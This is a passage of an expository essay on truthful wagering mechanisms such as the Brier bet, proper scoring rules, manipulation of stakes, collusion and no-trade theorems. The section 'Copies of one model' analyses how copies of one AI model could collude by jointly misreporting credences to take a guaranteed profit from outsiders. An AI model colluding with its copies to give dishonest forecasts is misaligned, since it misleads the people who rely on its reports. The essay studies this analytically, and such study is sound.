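The small bets can differ in size. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) presents Schervish's (1989) result that almost any proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, each of which depends on the forecast only through whether it is above or below one threshold. In a wager, the thresholds are the prices of the small bets and the weights are the numbers of contracts. The Brier score gives every price equal weight. Other weights also reward honesty, since an agent still wants to accept exactly the bets it considers favorable.

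### Forecasters who pay each other

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, arrived at bets of this kind by asking how to reward several forecasters for honesty out of a fixed budget. Their solution pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. These payments always sum to zero, and a forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted from its score, so any proper scoring rule remains proper. With two forecasters and the Brier score, this scheme is the Brier bet.

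In *Even Odds*, Garrabrant starts from two requirements for the bet rather than from scores. Neither agent should be able to raise its expected profit by misreporting, and both should expect the same profit if they are honest. He acknowledges other definitions of a fair bet but prefers equal expected profit.

Equal profit requires the midpoint price, which leaves the number of contracts, n, to be found. Suppose A has credence p and B reports q. If A raises its report slightly above p, by d, the price rises by d/2 on all n contracts, which costs A nd/2. But A also buys more contracts. If n grows at a rate n′ as A's report rises, A buys n′d extra contracts and expects to gain (p − q)/2 on each. Honesty can be optimal only if the cost and the gain cancel, so

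n = n′ · (p − q).

Garrabrant solves this differential equation in different notation. The solution is a stake proportional to the gap between the reports. If the constant of proportionality depended on B's report, A would still have an incentive to report honestly, but B would not.

Garrabrant's example is a bet between a man who is 99 percent sure of something and a friend who puts it at 67 percent. With a scale of $25, the man puts in $13.28 and his friend puts in $2.72. This is equivalent to the man buying 16 contracts from his friend at $0.83 each, and each of them expects to gain $2.56. A commenter on the post suggested a mnemonic for the rule: "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." Surprise means the gap between the report and the outcome, so its square is the Brier score.

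With the price at the midpoint of the two reports, A does best to report its true credence of 0.8 only if the stake is exactly proportional to the gap between the reports. If the stake grew with the square of the gap and A knew B would report 0.6, A would do best to report 0.867, exaggerating the disagreement to get a larger bet. If the stake grew with the square root of the gap, A would do best to report 0.733.

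Sensible-looking changes to a truthful rule can therefore make it untruthful. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, modified Kilgour and Gerchak's rule so that forecasters in effect bet against one another, each aiming to maximize the long-run growth of its wealth. The modified rule is not proper, although nearly honest reporting is an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

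### The Brier betting mechanism

Lambert and colleagues derived the Brier bet by making two changes to parimutuel betting. First, they multiplied each bettor's net payment by the winning side's share of the money bet. If two people bet $10 each on opposite outcomes, the winner gains $5 instead of $10. With this change, a bettor should always back the outcome it thinks more likely, whatever the others do.

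But a bettor with a credence of 0.6 would still place the same bet as one with a credence of 0.9. So Lambert and colleagues also let bettors state probabilities, and replaced the all-or-nothing result of each bet with a Brier score. In the resulting mechanism, each agent chooses a report and a wager, the largest amount it is willing to lose. Let agent i report rᵢ and wager wᵢ, let W be the sum of all the wagers, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then agent i pays agent j

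(wᵢwⱼ/W) · [(rᵢ − x)² − (rⱼ − x)²] = (wᵢwⱼ/W) · 2(rᵢ − rⱼ) · ((rᵢ + rⱼ)/2 − x).

A negative payment goes from j to i. The left side is the difference between two Brier scores, and the right side is a trade of 2(rᵢ − rⱼ) contracts at the midpoint. In a group of any size, every pair of members is therefore making a separate Brier bet, with a scale that depends on the members' wagers. If two agents wager $20 each, the scale is $10.

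Lambert and colleagues also proved that this is essentially the only mechanism with five properties, provided that the payments vary smoothly with the reports:

- The payments do not depend on who the agents are.
- An agent's expected share of the pot rises as its report gets closer to the true probability.
- Its expected share falls as another agent's report gets closer to the true probability.
- Splitting a wager among several identities that make the same report changes nothing for the other agents.
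- Multiplying all the wagers by the same number leaves every agent's share unchanged.

The only remaining choice is a constant between 0 and 1 that shrinks all the payments. When two agents divide a fixed pot, only the Brier bet satisfies the first three properties. Honesty follows from the second property, although the list does not mention it. That property must hold for every possible true probability, so it holds for whatever probability an agent believes is the true one.

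The second property also singles out the Brier score. It requires a report that is 0.05 too high to earn the same on average as one that is 0.05 too low. In terms of small bets, there must be as many contracts priced at each distance up to 0.05 above a credence as at the same distance below it. This can hold for every credence and every size of error only if every price has the same number of contracts.

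Distance from the true probability is the right measure of accuracy for some events but not others. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.01, reports of 0.02 and 0 are equally far off, but someone who acts on the report of 0 may take no precautions. Lambert and colleagues show that if the only requirement is that moving a report to the true probability raises the expected share, any strictly proper scoring rule with scores between 0 and 1 works. Their uniqueness result therefore supports the Brier bet only where errors of equal size matter equally.

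### The gentleman's bet

Aldous and Bruss studied whether people who estimate probabilities more accurately win more money. They made the simplifying assumption that an agent trades in proportion to its perceived advantage, the gap between its credence and the price. This is roughly the Kelly strategy, which sizes bets to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. At the midpoint price, A's perceived advantage is (a − b)/2. If A buys 40 contracts per unit of advantage, it buys 20(a − b) contracts, which is the Brier bet with a scale of $10.

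So the "gentleman's bet" is a Brier bet, which answers the question in their footnote about whether misstating a probability might be advantageous. It isn't, as long as both the stake and the price depend on the stated probabilities. Suppose A pretends that its credence is 0.65. At the resulting price of 0.625, A wants to buy seven contracts, because it really values them at 0.80. But B sees an advantage of only 0.025 and will sell just one. A's expected gain falls to $0.175, as in the table. If A could make B sell all seven, it would expect to gain $1.225 and the misstatement would pay.

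Aldous and Bruss also show that if both agents' credences are right on average, A's average gain per bet is the scale times the difference between the variance of B's errors and the variance of A's. For example, if B's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and A's have one of 0.1, A gains an average of $0.30 per bet at a scale of $10. The result holds even if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. But Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, because squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for such events.

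### A bet on logarithmic scores

The logarithmic score does penalise errors about unlikely events heavily. It is the logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. If the agents bet on the difference between their scores, A gains ln(a/b) if the event happens and ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) if it does not. The score is strictly proper, so honesty is again a dominant strategy.

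With reports of 0.8 and 0.6 and a scale of $10, A stands to win $2.88 or lose $6.93. This amounts to buying 9.81 contracts at 0.707, slightly above the midpoint. A expects to gain $0.92 and B expects to gain $1.05. The expected gain of an honest agent with credence p, when the other reports q, is the scale times

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain it through repeated betting at fair odds. If one bettor divides their wealth between the outcomes according to the true probability p and another does so according to q, the divergence is how much faster the first bettor's log wealth grows. Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence, so the two agents usually expect different profits. If A's credence is 0.99 and B's is 0.5, A expects to gain $6.37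 and B $16.14.

Under the logarithmic score, an agent's possible loss is also unlimited. Against a B that reports 0.5, A can lose $39 if it reports 0.99, $62 if it reports 0.999 and $85 if it reports 0.9999. In a Brier bet at the same scale, A could lose at most $7.50 against this B. The difference comes from the sizes of the small bets. The logarithmic score puts 1/(x(1 − x)) contracts at each price x, about 25 times as many near 0.99 as near 0.5, and the total number over all prices is infinite.

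Those extra contracts discourage overconfidence. A commenter on *Even Odds* objected that the Brier bet barely penalizes an agent for claiming 99.999 percent when it should claim 99. At a scale of $10, this exaggeration costs the agent an expected tenth of a cent under the Brier bet and 59 cents under a bet on logarithmic scores.

As a compromise, Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, add a small constant to each probability before taking its logarithm, then add a correction that keeps the score strictly proper. With a constant of 0.01 and a scale of $10, A can lose $39.64 if it reports certainty against B's 0.5, instead of an unlimited amount. The two agents' expected profits still differ, because among smooth scoring rules only the Brier score makes them equal for every pair of credences.

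## What does a truthful wager cost, and how can agents get round it?

Honest reporting maximizes an agent's expected winnings in a Brier bet because the stake shrinks as the reports converge, but this also means that agents who nearly agree can bet very little. If A's credence is 0.71 and B's is 0.69, A can buy only 0.4 contracts at a scale of $10, and each agent expects to gain less than half a cent. If both were willing to lose up to $10, A could buy 14.3 contracts at $0.70 each, and each agent would expect to gain about 14 cents. With credences of 0.8 and 0.6, each agent expects to gain $0.40 from the Brier bet but would expect $1.43 from trading 14.3 contracts at the same price.

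A commenter on *Even Odds* had tried the rule in two places. In one, two prominent users refused to use it again because their bet was much smaller than they had expected.

Larger groups have the same problem. *Eliciting and Aggregating Information for Better Decision Making* (Freeman, 2018) applies Lambert and colleagues' mechanism to four agents that each wager $1 and report probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Their worst possible losses add up to $0.89 of the $4 wagered. The agent reporting 0.5 also ends up with contracts that the agent reporting 0.7 values more highly and still has the money to buy.

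### Why no rule avoids the cost

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, prove that no wagering rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- An agent can never do better than to report its credence, whatever the others report.
- No honest agent expects to lose by taking part.
- The organizer never has to add money.
- No further bet remains that would benefit one agent without harming another.

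The result resembles Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but it also covers bets in which the reports decide who buys, and it holds for any number of agents.

The fourth condition, that no worthwhile bet remains, rewards misreporting. It requires a price at which every agent with a higher credence has spent its whole wager buying and every agent with a lower one has spent its whole wager selling. An agent can then move its report toward the other agent's without reducing its stake. Suppose A and B trade at the midpoint of their reports until A has spent $10. A expects a profit of $1.43 if it reports honestly, but if it reports 0.61, it buys 16.5 contracts at $0.605 each and expects a profit of $3.22.

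Freeman shows that a rule can meet any three of the conditions. An organizer that confiscates every wager leaves agents no money for further bets and no reason to lie, but nobody would join. An organizer that sells unlimited contracts at a fixed price also gives agents no reason to lie, but it may go bankrupt. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan add in *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* that if the organizer can neither lose nor keep money, only a rule that lets one agent dictate the result can achieve both honesty and full trade.

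The parimutuel consensus mechanism, a variant of racetrack betting, gives up honesty instead. It finds a single price at which the agents can put their whole wagers on the sides they prefer, and any agent whose report equals the price makes up the difference. If A and B wager $10 each and B honestly reports 0.6, the price is 0.6 and B expects to gain nothing. If B reported 0.79, it would expect to gain $2.41. Freeman and Pennock show in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that honesty becomes optimal as the number of agents grows large. They also found that profitable misreports were rare in simulations with real contest data, but this doesn't help two agents betting alone.

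### Auctions and lotteries

The double clinching auction meets the first three conditions and nearly meets the fourth. An organizer sells equal numbers of contracts that pay 1 if the event happens and contracts that pay 1 if it does not, so it pays out exactly 1 per pair. It sells each kind in a separate auction with a rising price. Whenever the combined demand of all agents but one falls below the number of contracts left, that one agent buys the difference at the current price. With the number of contracts fixed, an agent's report determines when it stops buying, but not the price of contracts it has already bought.

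The organizer chooses the number of contracts so that the lowest selling prices in the two auctions add up to 1, which protects it from a loss. Freeman proves that an agent can't profit by using its report to change this number.

Freeman and colleagues tested several rules on people's forecasts for 1,643 American football games, assuming equal wagers. For every $1 wagered, the agents valued what they received at $1.33 under the auction and $1.09 under Lambert and colleagues' mechanism with Brier scores. But under the auction, other reports can do just as well as an honest one, and the organizer may keep some of the money. The auction also makes no trades with fewer than four agents, so it can't replace a wager between two.

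Chen and colleagues get around the theorem with a lottery. Each agent receives tickets in proportion to the money it would have had after an ordinary wager, and the holder of the winning ticket takes the whole pot. Suppose A and B wager $20 each, which gives a Brier bet with a scale of $10. If the event happens, A would have ended an ordinary wager with $21.20, so it wins the $40 pot with probability 0.53. If the event does not happen, that probability is 0.43.

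This meets the formal condition for full trade, because neither agent can promise money that it might lose in the lottery. But A still expects to gain only $0.40, as in the Brier bet, and now risks losing $20 instead of $2.80. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs vary widely and that everyone except the winner loses money. They suggest running the lottery only some of the time and the ordinary wager otherwise.

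### Enlarging the bet after the reports

Since a Brier bet leaves money unused, agents may try to enlarge it. Suppose B reports 0.6 and A, whose credence is 0.8, reports 0.65. A has to stake $0.625 and B $0.375, and A expects to gain $0.175. A then says the stakes are too small and proposes multiplying both by 4.48. A would now stake $2.80, the same as after an honest report, but expect to gain $0.78 instead of $0.40. B expects to gain $0.11 from the enlarged bet, so it has reason to accept, although it would have expected $0.40 if A had been honest.

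*Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, a blog post from July 2025, describes this trick. It gives the factor as 7.37, because it divides $2.80 by B's amount instead of A's. At that factor, A would have to put in $4.61.

People may miss the trick because they pay more attention to odds than to amounts. The post's author asked 34 people to imagine that they were 80 percent sure of an event and could back it at odds of either 3 to 2 or 3 to 1, without knowing the size of either bet. Eighteen chose the better odds, eleven suspected a trick, and only five correctly answered that the better choice depends on the amounts.

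Agents can prevent this by agreeing on the scale before anyone reports and then sticking to the amounts the rule gives. If A knows that B will never agree to enlarge the bet, reporting 0.65 only lowers A's expected gain.

### Betting again with the money left over

Wei Dai, commenting on *Even Odds*, objected that the agents can always bet again with the money they did not put in, and that expecting to do so changes what they report the first time. For example, if A honestly reports 0.8, B knows that A would pay up to 0.80 for more contracts and can hold out for 0.79.

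The second bet can distort the first even if the agents don't haggle over it. Suppose they expect A to buy four more contracts afterwards, at the midpoint of their first reports. A's expected gain from both bets, with a scale of $10, is

10[(0.8 − b)² − (0.8 − a)²] + 4[0.8 − (a + b)/2],

where a and b are the first reports. This is highest when a = 0.70, whatever B reports. By the same argument, B does best to report 0.70 as well. The Brier bet then disappears, and an observer would conclude that the agents agree. Each expects $0.40 from the second bet and nothing from the first, whereas both would have expected $0.80 in total if both had been honest.

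Wei Dai tentatively proposed that a third party charge a fee based on the stated probabilities. A simpler solution is to forbid side bets. An organizer that controls the agents' accounts can enforce this, but two people who meet every week can easily evade it. Repeated betting is also harmless if the agents fix the number of Brier bets and their scales in advance, because three bets at $10 then equal one at $30. The first report matters only if it affects the terms of a later bet.

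### Overstating the maximum stake

If the scale has to be fixed before the agents report, someone has to choose it. Garrabrant's answer was to ask each agent for the most it is willing to lose and use the smaller amount. But an agent rarely risks the whole maximum it states. If A reports 0.8 at a scale of $10, it can lose at most $6.40, and only if B reports 0. If A is unwilling to lose more than $10, it can therefore safely claim a maximum of $15.63.

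A can safely propose an even higher scale if it makes a more moderate report. If A expects B to report 0.6 and accept any scale, A does best to propose a scale of $17.78 and report 0.75. It then expects to gain $0.667, compared with $0.625 if it reports honestly and proposes a scale of $15.63. In both cases A can lose at most $10.

Freeman finds the same problem in his example with four agents. The agent with credence 0.7 expects to gain $0.17 if it truthfully says it is willing to lose $1. If it claims $2.04 instead, it expects to gain $0.26 and still cannot lose more than $1. If it also lowers its report to 0.6, it can claim $2.78 with the same maximum loss and expects to gain $0.30. The double clinching auction makes such claims riskier because, whatever an agent reports and claims, some combination of the others' reports and wagers would make it lose the full amount it claimed.

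Garrabrant would require both agents to have the money they say they are willing to bet. A deposit stops an agent with only $10 from claiming $17.78, but it doesn't stop an agent that has $100 and prefers to risk only $10. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* recommends committing to the same maximum for every bet, about four times the amount one usually wants to win or lose. An organizer could also set the scale of the bet without consulting the agents. If it chooses an amount that both can comfortably lose, neither has a reason to distort its report to limit its losses, but the stakes will often be very small.

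### A sure profit for the agent in the middle

New problems arise when more than two agents bet in pairs. Suppose three agents honestly report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and every pair makes a Brier bet with a scale of 1. The agent at 0.5 buys 0.6 contracts from the agent at 0.2 for 0.35 each and sells 0.6 to the agent at 0.8 for 0.65 each. It makes 0.18 whatever happens, in the same way as the broker who profited by buying from one bettor and selling to another.

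Honesty is still profitable. An agent with credence 0.9 could report 0.5 to secure the 0.18, but it would expect to gain more by reporting 0.9. However, an agent that knows nothing about the event can also make the sure profit if it has seen the other reports.

In 2014, Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan proposed a remedy that Freeman and colleagues call no-arbitrage wagering. It compares each agent's score with the score that the average of the other agents' reports would have earned, rather than with the average of the other agents' scores. In this example, the other two reports average 0.5, so the middle agent gains nothing. But the payments no longer balance, and the organizer keeps 0.27 in either outcome. In the football simulations, this rule cut the agents' expected gain from about 9 cents per dollar wagered to about 5.

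An agent can also exploit pairwise betting by entering under several names. Suppose every pair bets at a scale of $10 and B reports 0.6. If A opens four accounts that each report 0.65, it puts in $2.50 in total and expects to gain $0.70. This works like the rescaling trick, but A doesn't need B's consent. Lambert and colleagues' mechanism prevents it because the scale of its bets depends on the wagers, not the number of accounts.

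### Collusion against a third agent

Suppose the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 agree to share their winnings. If they report honestly, their Brier scores add up to 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If they both report 0.5 instead, the scores add up to 0.50. Their combined payment from the third agent therefore rises by 0.18 in either outcome, whatever that agent reports.

Any shared report between about 0.42 and 0.58 guarantees the conspirators a profit, so they do not have to choose exactly 0.5. An observer who sees two identical reports therefore can't work out the original credences, and may take the agreement as evidence that the forecast is reliable.

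Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, trace this observation to French (1985), who made it about forecasters paid by Brier score. Chun and Shachter later showed that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this kind of collusion, as do Kilgour and Gerchak's rule and Lambert and colleagues' mechanism. The forecasters don't have to know each other, because an intermediary could collect their forecasts, submit the average under each name and keep the profit.

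Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly truthful rule could prevent collusion. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, as long as no agent reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. But with only five agents and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the organizer might have to pay as much as 10¹³. The organizer could shrink all the payments, but agents whose reports average about 0.5 would then earn almost nothing whatever they reported. Freeman and colleagues' other rule accepts any report and pays partly according to which side of a threshold the report is on. An honest report is then never worse than any other, but a misreport often costs the agent nothing.

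In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) proved that Chun and Shachter's doubt was unfounded. With m agents, their rule pays each agent its own score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the average of the other reports, plus a correction that the agent can't influence. Any group's reports then affect its total payment only through their average, and changing that average lowers the total in at least one outcome. Each agent still does strictly best by reporting honestly, but with more than two agents the payments don't sum to zero, so the organizer has to cover shortfalls or keep surpluses.

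This rule prevents only collusion that guarantees a profit. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that if all the agents assign a probability of 0.5, they can all report 1 and expect to earn more, although they will earn less in one of the two outcomes. With three agents, each expects an extra 0.75, on a scale where the Brier score runs from 0 to 1.

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to close this gap by collecting the reports first and then randomly pairing the agents for Brier bets. He proves that two agents in the same pair can't profit by colluding, but his proof doesn't cover colluding agents in different pairs. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 each face an outsider, they still gain 0.18 together by both reporting 0.5. If they face each other, they gain and lose nothing together. With four agents, they face outsiders two-thirds of the time,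 so colluding earns them 0.12 on average and never leaves them worse off.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model may find it easier to collude than people do. In the example, the agent with credence 0.8 expects to lose 0.09 by lowering its own report to 0.5, but it expects the pair to gain 0.27 when its partner raises its report from 0.2 to 0.5. Strangers would have to agree to change their reports and trust each other to share the winnings. Two copies might both change their reports without communicating if each expects the other to reason as it does and their payments go into one account. If each copy cares only about its own payment and they can't transfer money, neither has a reason to change its report.

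Which copies of an agent can gain by colluding depends on the betting rule. Under pairwise Brier bets, copies that have read different documents and disagree can expect to gain from outsiders by misreporting together, but copies with the same credence can't. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule prevents disagreeing copies from guaranteeing themselves a profit, but it rewards a group that shares a credence of 0.5 for claiming certainty.

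Two agents betting alone have no third agent to exploit, and since A's gain is always B's loss, their total is zero whatever they report. Neyman and Roughgarden note that this is true for a bet using any strictly proper score. But if a sponsor paid each agent 1 minus its Brier score, A and B could both report 0.7 instead of 0.8 and 0.6 and together collect an extra 0.02 whatever the outcome.

Without outside money, the two agents gain nothing as a pair by colluding, but they won't necessarily be honest. If A and B share an account, no pair of reports changes its balance, so they have no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A Brier bet therefore rewards honesty only if each agent cares more about its own winnings than about the other's.

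## What happens when agents learn from each other's willingness to bet?

So far, B's credence has stayed at 0.6 no matter how keen A is to buy. Suppose instead that A and B have a common prior of 0.5, as in the earlier example, where A's test is right 80 percent of the time and B's is right 60 percent. Both know how accurate the tests are, but neither sees the other's result.

A offers to buy a contract at 0.70. B can infer from the offer that A's test was positive, because a negative result would have left A's credence at 0.2. B's credence then rises to 0.857 if its own test was also positive, or to 0.727 if it was negative. In both cases the contract is worth more than 0.70 to B, so B refuses to sell.

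A could offer 0.75 instead, but B would sell at that price only if its test was negative. The contract would then be worth 0.727, so A would have overpaid. No other price works either, because B never sells below 0.727 and A overpays whenever B sells above it.

### Why the agents cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

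If two agents share a common prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Suppose instead that it is common knowledge that A's credence is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. Consider every situation that A thinks possible, or thinks B might think possible, and so on. A's credence must be 0.8 in all of them, or it would not be common knowledge. A's evidence sorts these situations into groups, and the event has a probability of 0.8 within each group, so it has a probability of 0.8 over the whole set. The same argument applied to B gives 0.6. This is a contradiction, because agents with a common prior assign the event only one probability over that set.

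The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* points out that knowing each other's credences isn't enough to make two agents agree. It also describes a later result by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which two agents take turns stating their credences, revising them each time, until they agree. In the example with two tests, A says 0.8, B says 0.6, and both move to 0.857 after one exchange.

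### Why they cannot bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. Suppose it is common knowledge that A and B both expect to gain from a bet. Before seeing any evidence, they could have agreed to make the bet if and only if this became common knowledge, and both would have expected to gain from that agreement. But with a common prior, whatever A expected to gain, B expected to lose, so they can't both have expected to gain.

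The theorem also covers agents who start with different credences. If they have already made all the bets they want and agree on how to interpret new evidence, private evidence gives them no reason to bet again. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example of how much reasoning the agents may need. In it, one of five signals occurs, and each agent learns only roughly which one.

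| Signal | Probability of the signal | Chance of the event | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In the proposed bet, B pays A a dollar if the event happens, and A pays B a dollar if it does not. Suppose signal 3 occurs. A's credence is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so if neither considers what the other's willingness to bet implies, both accept and each expects to gain 33 cents.

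If A is more careful, it asks what it would learn from B's acceptance. If B acts only on its own credence, it accepts under both signal 3 and signal 4. A therefore learns nothing and still accepts, and B reasons the same way.

A fully rational A also considers when B would refuse. A refuses under signal 5, so if B has learned that the signal is 4 or 5, it can get a bet only under signal 4, when the event is likely and B would probably lose. B would therefore refuse. If B accepts, A can infer that the signal is 3, so the chance of the event is 0.50 and the bet has zero expected value for both agents. Even a slight dislike of risk would make both refuse.

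Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) show in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior, and it is common knowledge what each might have learned, then discussing whether a bet is acceptable is enough to make it unacceptable. In the example, A first says it would accept, which rules out signal 5. B says the same, which rules out signals 1 and 4. A now knows the signal is 3 and withdraws.

### Honesty when both agents must take part

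These theorems are about whether agents will bet at all. An agent that has no choice about betting should still report its credence in a Brier bet with a fixed scale, provided that neither agent sees the other's report before making its own. A's report affects only A's score, even if B's report would have changed A's mind.

If we treat the Brier bet as many small bets, agent A buys at 0.75 only if agent B's report is below 0.75, and a low report from B is evidence against the event. In the double auction with one indivisible contract, A would have to account for that evidence when bidding.

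Suppose A raises its report from just below 0.75 to just above it. If B's report is lower, A now buys a contract at 0.75 that it would not have bought. If B's report is higher, A no longer sells a contract at 0.75 that it would have sold. Either change leaves A 0.25 better off if the event happens and 0.75 worse off if it does not. A therefore only needs to consider whether its credence is above 0.75, whichever side of that price B's report is on.

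An honest agent can still expect to lose money. In the example with two tests, A's expected Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.24, so at a scale of $10, B loses an average of $0.80 per bet to A. If B ignored its test and reported 0.5, it would lose an average of $0.90. B can't reduce its expected loss by misreporting, but it could avoid the loss by not betting.

### Whether agents will take part

If the agents share a prior, their expected gains sum to zero before they see any evidence, so if B knows that A's test is better, B declines the bet. If each agent knows only how good its own evidence is, agents can drop out in stages. Suppose their expected Brier scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. If everyone took part, the average opponent would score 0.125, so agents expecting a worse score would drop out. The average among the rest would be about 0.06, so more would drop out, and this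 would continue until only agents with perfect evidence were left.

A sponsor could pay agents to take part. A fee of $0.80 would let B break even, and honesty would still be B's best choice because the fee doesn't depend on B's report. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the sponsor could also join the wager with its own probability and deposit. Forecasters then profit from the sponsor only if they are more accurate than it is, which discourages those who know less.

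Letting agents choose whether to bet can also distort their reports. Suppose A must bet but B joins only when its test is positive. A's report matters only if B joins, so A should report 0.857, the credence it would have if it knew that B's test was positive, instead of its actual credence of 0.80. An observer who mistook 0.857 for A's actual credence and combined it with B's 0.6 would count B's test twice and arrive at 0.90.

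Lambert and colleagues analyse this problem for groups of any size. They assume that agents share a prior and choose their own wagers, and that some enjoy betting enough to take part at a loss. In equilibrium, an agent reports

credence − Cov(s, x) / (1 − E[s]),

where s is the agent's share of all the money wagered and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The covariance and the expected share both depend on what the agent knows. If other agents wager more when the event is going to happen, the agent's share is smaller in those cases, the covariance is negative and the agent reports too high a number. It does so because its own score affects its payoff more when the others have wagered more.

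In one example, an event has an even chance of happening. One agent knows nothing and bets $1 for fun, while another knows the outcome and bets $10. A third bets $10 only if it has learned that the event will not happen. The first agent's credence is 0.5, but it reports 42/85, or about 0.494, because more money is at stake when the event doesn't happen.

The distortion can't exceed E[s]/(1 − E[s]), where E[s] is the share of the money the agent expects to contribute. An agent that expects to contribute 1 percent therefore misreports by at most about 0.01. For two agents with equal wagers the limit is 1, which allows any misreport, so a pair needs a different safeguard, such as a fixed scale and no right to withdraw. If the wagers can't vary, the covariance is zero and there is no distortion.

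### People who bet anyway

Many people bet with each other, although the no-trade theorem implies that they shouldn't if they share a prior and want only to profit. Whelan (2025), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied Betfair, where customers bet against each other and pay a commission on their winnings. In his model, people have different credences that are right on average, and they don't revise them when someone offers to take the other side. Those with the strongest opinions accept existing offers, while those with weaker opinions ask for better odds and wait for someone to accept.

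Whelan tested this on data from more than 200,000 soccer matches between 2022 and 2024. The odds just before kick-off were unbiased forecasts of the results. For bets on who would win, customers who accepted offers lost an average of 2.5 percent after commission, and those who posted offers gained 0.6 percent. The pattern of losses on bets placed before matches was close to what the model predicted, with larger percentage losses on unlikely outcomes.

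This is good evidence that disagreement can sustain a market and that its prices can still be accurate. It is weaker evidence that people's beliefs are fixed, since people who bet for fun would also trade. Whelan also warns that someone who copied the customers posting offers might not earn the same returns, because other people may be more likely to accept the offers that turn out badly for the poster. A bettor who worries about this is learning from the other side's willingness to bet.

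### Agents who learn a little from each other

Some agents revise their credences on hearing each other, but not enough to agree, which places them between agents with fixed beliefs and agents with a common prior. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considers two people with different priors and private evidence. If the evidence varies smoothly, each will bet on the event at good enough odds and against it at good enough odds, but will refuse both bets at odds in between.

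In *Bilateral Trading in Divisible Double Auctions*, Du and Zhu (2016) let the stake vary as well. They write about assets such as bonds, but a trader's valuation can also represent a credence. Each of the two traders values the asset at a weighted average of its own signal and the other's. Each submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at every price, and they trade at the price where the amount one would buy equals the amount the other would sell.

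If each trader gives its own signal a weight of 1, it ignores the other trader's signal, as with fixed beliefs. In equilibrium, the price is the midpoint of the two signals and the stake is proportional to the gap between them. This is the Brier bet, although nobody has imposed it. There is an equilibrium for every scale of the stakes.

With a weight of 0.75, the price is still the midpoint but the stake grows with the square of the gap. Suppose the signals are 0.8 and 0.6. Once A has inferred B's signal from the price, it values a contract at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. If B sells an amount proportional to (x − 0.6)ᵏ at price x, A's gain is proportional to

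(0.75 − x)(x − 0.6)ᵏ.

If k were 1, as in the Brier bet, A would do best to lower the price to 0.675. With k = 2, A loses more contracts when it lowers the price, and its best price is 0.70.

If both traders give their own signals the same weight w, the stake grows with the gap between their signals raised to the power 1/(2w − 1). The table shows how many contracts they trade when their signals are 0.8 and 0.6, if traders with signals of 0 and 1 would trade 20.

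| Weight on own signal | Credences after learning both signals | Power of the gap | Contracts traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.65 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 and 0.68 | 5 | 0.006 |

As the weight approaches one half, the traders come close to agreeing once they know both signals. Du and Zhu prove that trade then disappears in the equilibria they describe, provided that at least one trader values each extra unit slightly less than the last. This is consistent with the no-trade theorem. The price still equals the average of the signals however small the trade, so an observer can learn something even from a tiny one. An observer who also knows the weight and the scale can work out both signals from the price and the stake.

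### Before or after hearing the other agent

In Du and Zhu's equilibrium, a trader would not change its schedule if it learned the other's signal. They point out that traders could therefore propose prices and quantities back and forth instead of submitting everything at once. The Brier bet lacks this property, because if A learned that B's signal was 0.6 and lowered its credence to 0.75, it would report 0.75.

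The order of reports therefore determines which credence a Brier bet elicits. If the reports are simultaneous, each agent reports what it believed before hearing the other. If B sees A's report first, B reports what it believes afterwards. A may then no longer report honestly, because its report now affects both agents' scores.

In the example with two tests, if A reports first and honestly, B learns A's evidence and combines it with its own. A then loses about 4 cents per bet at a scale of $10, whereas it would gain 80 cents if the two reported simultaneously. If B simply trusts A's report, A can avoid the loss by claiming to be certain, because B will then report certainty too and there will be no bet.

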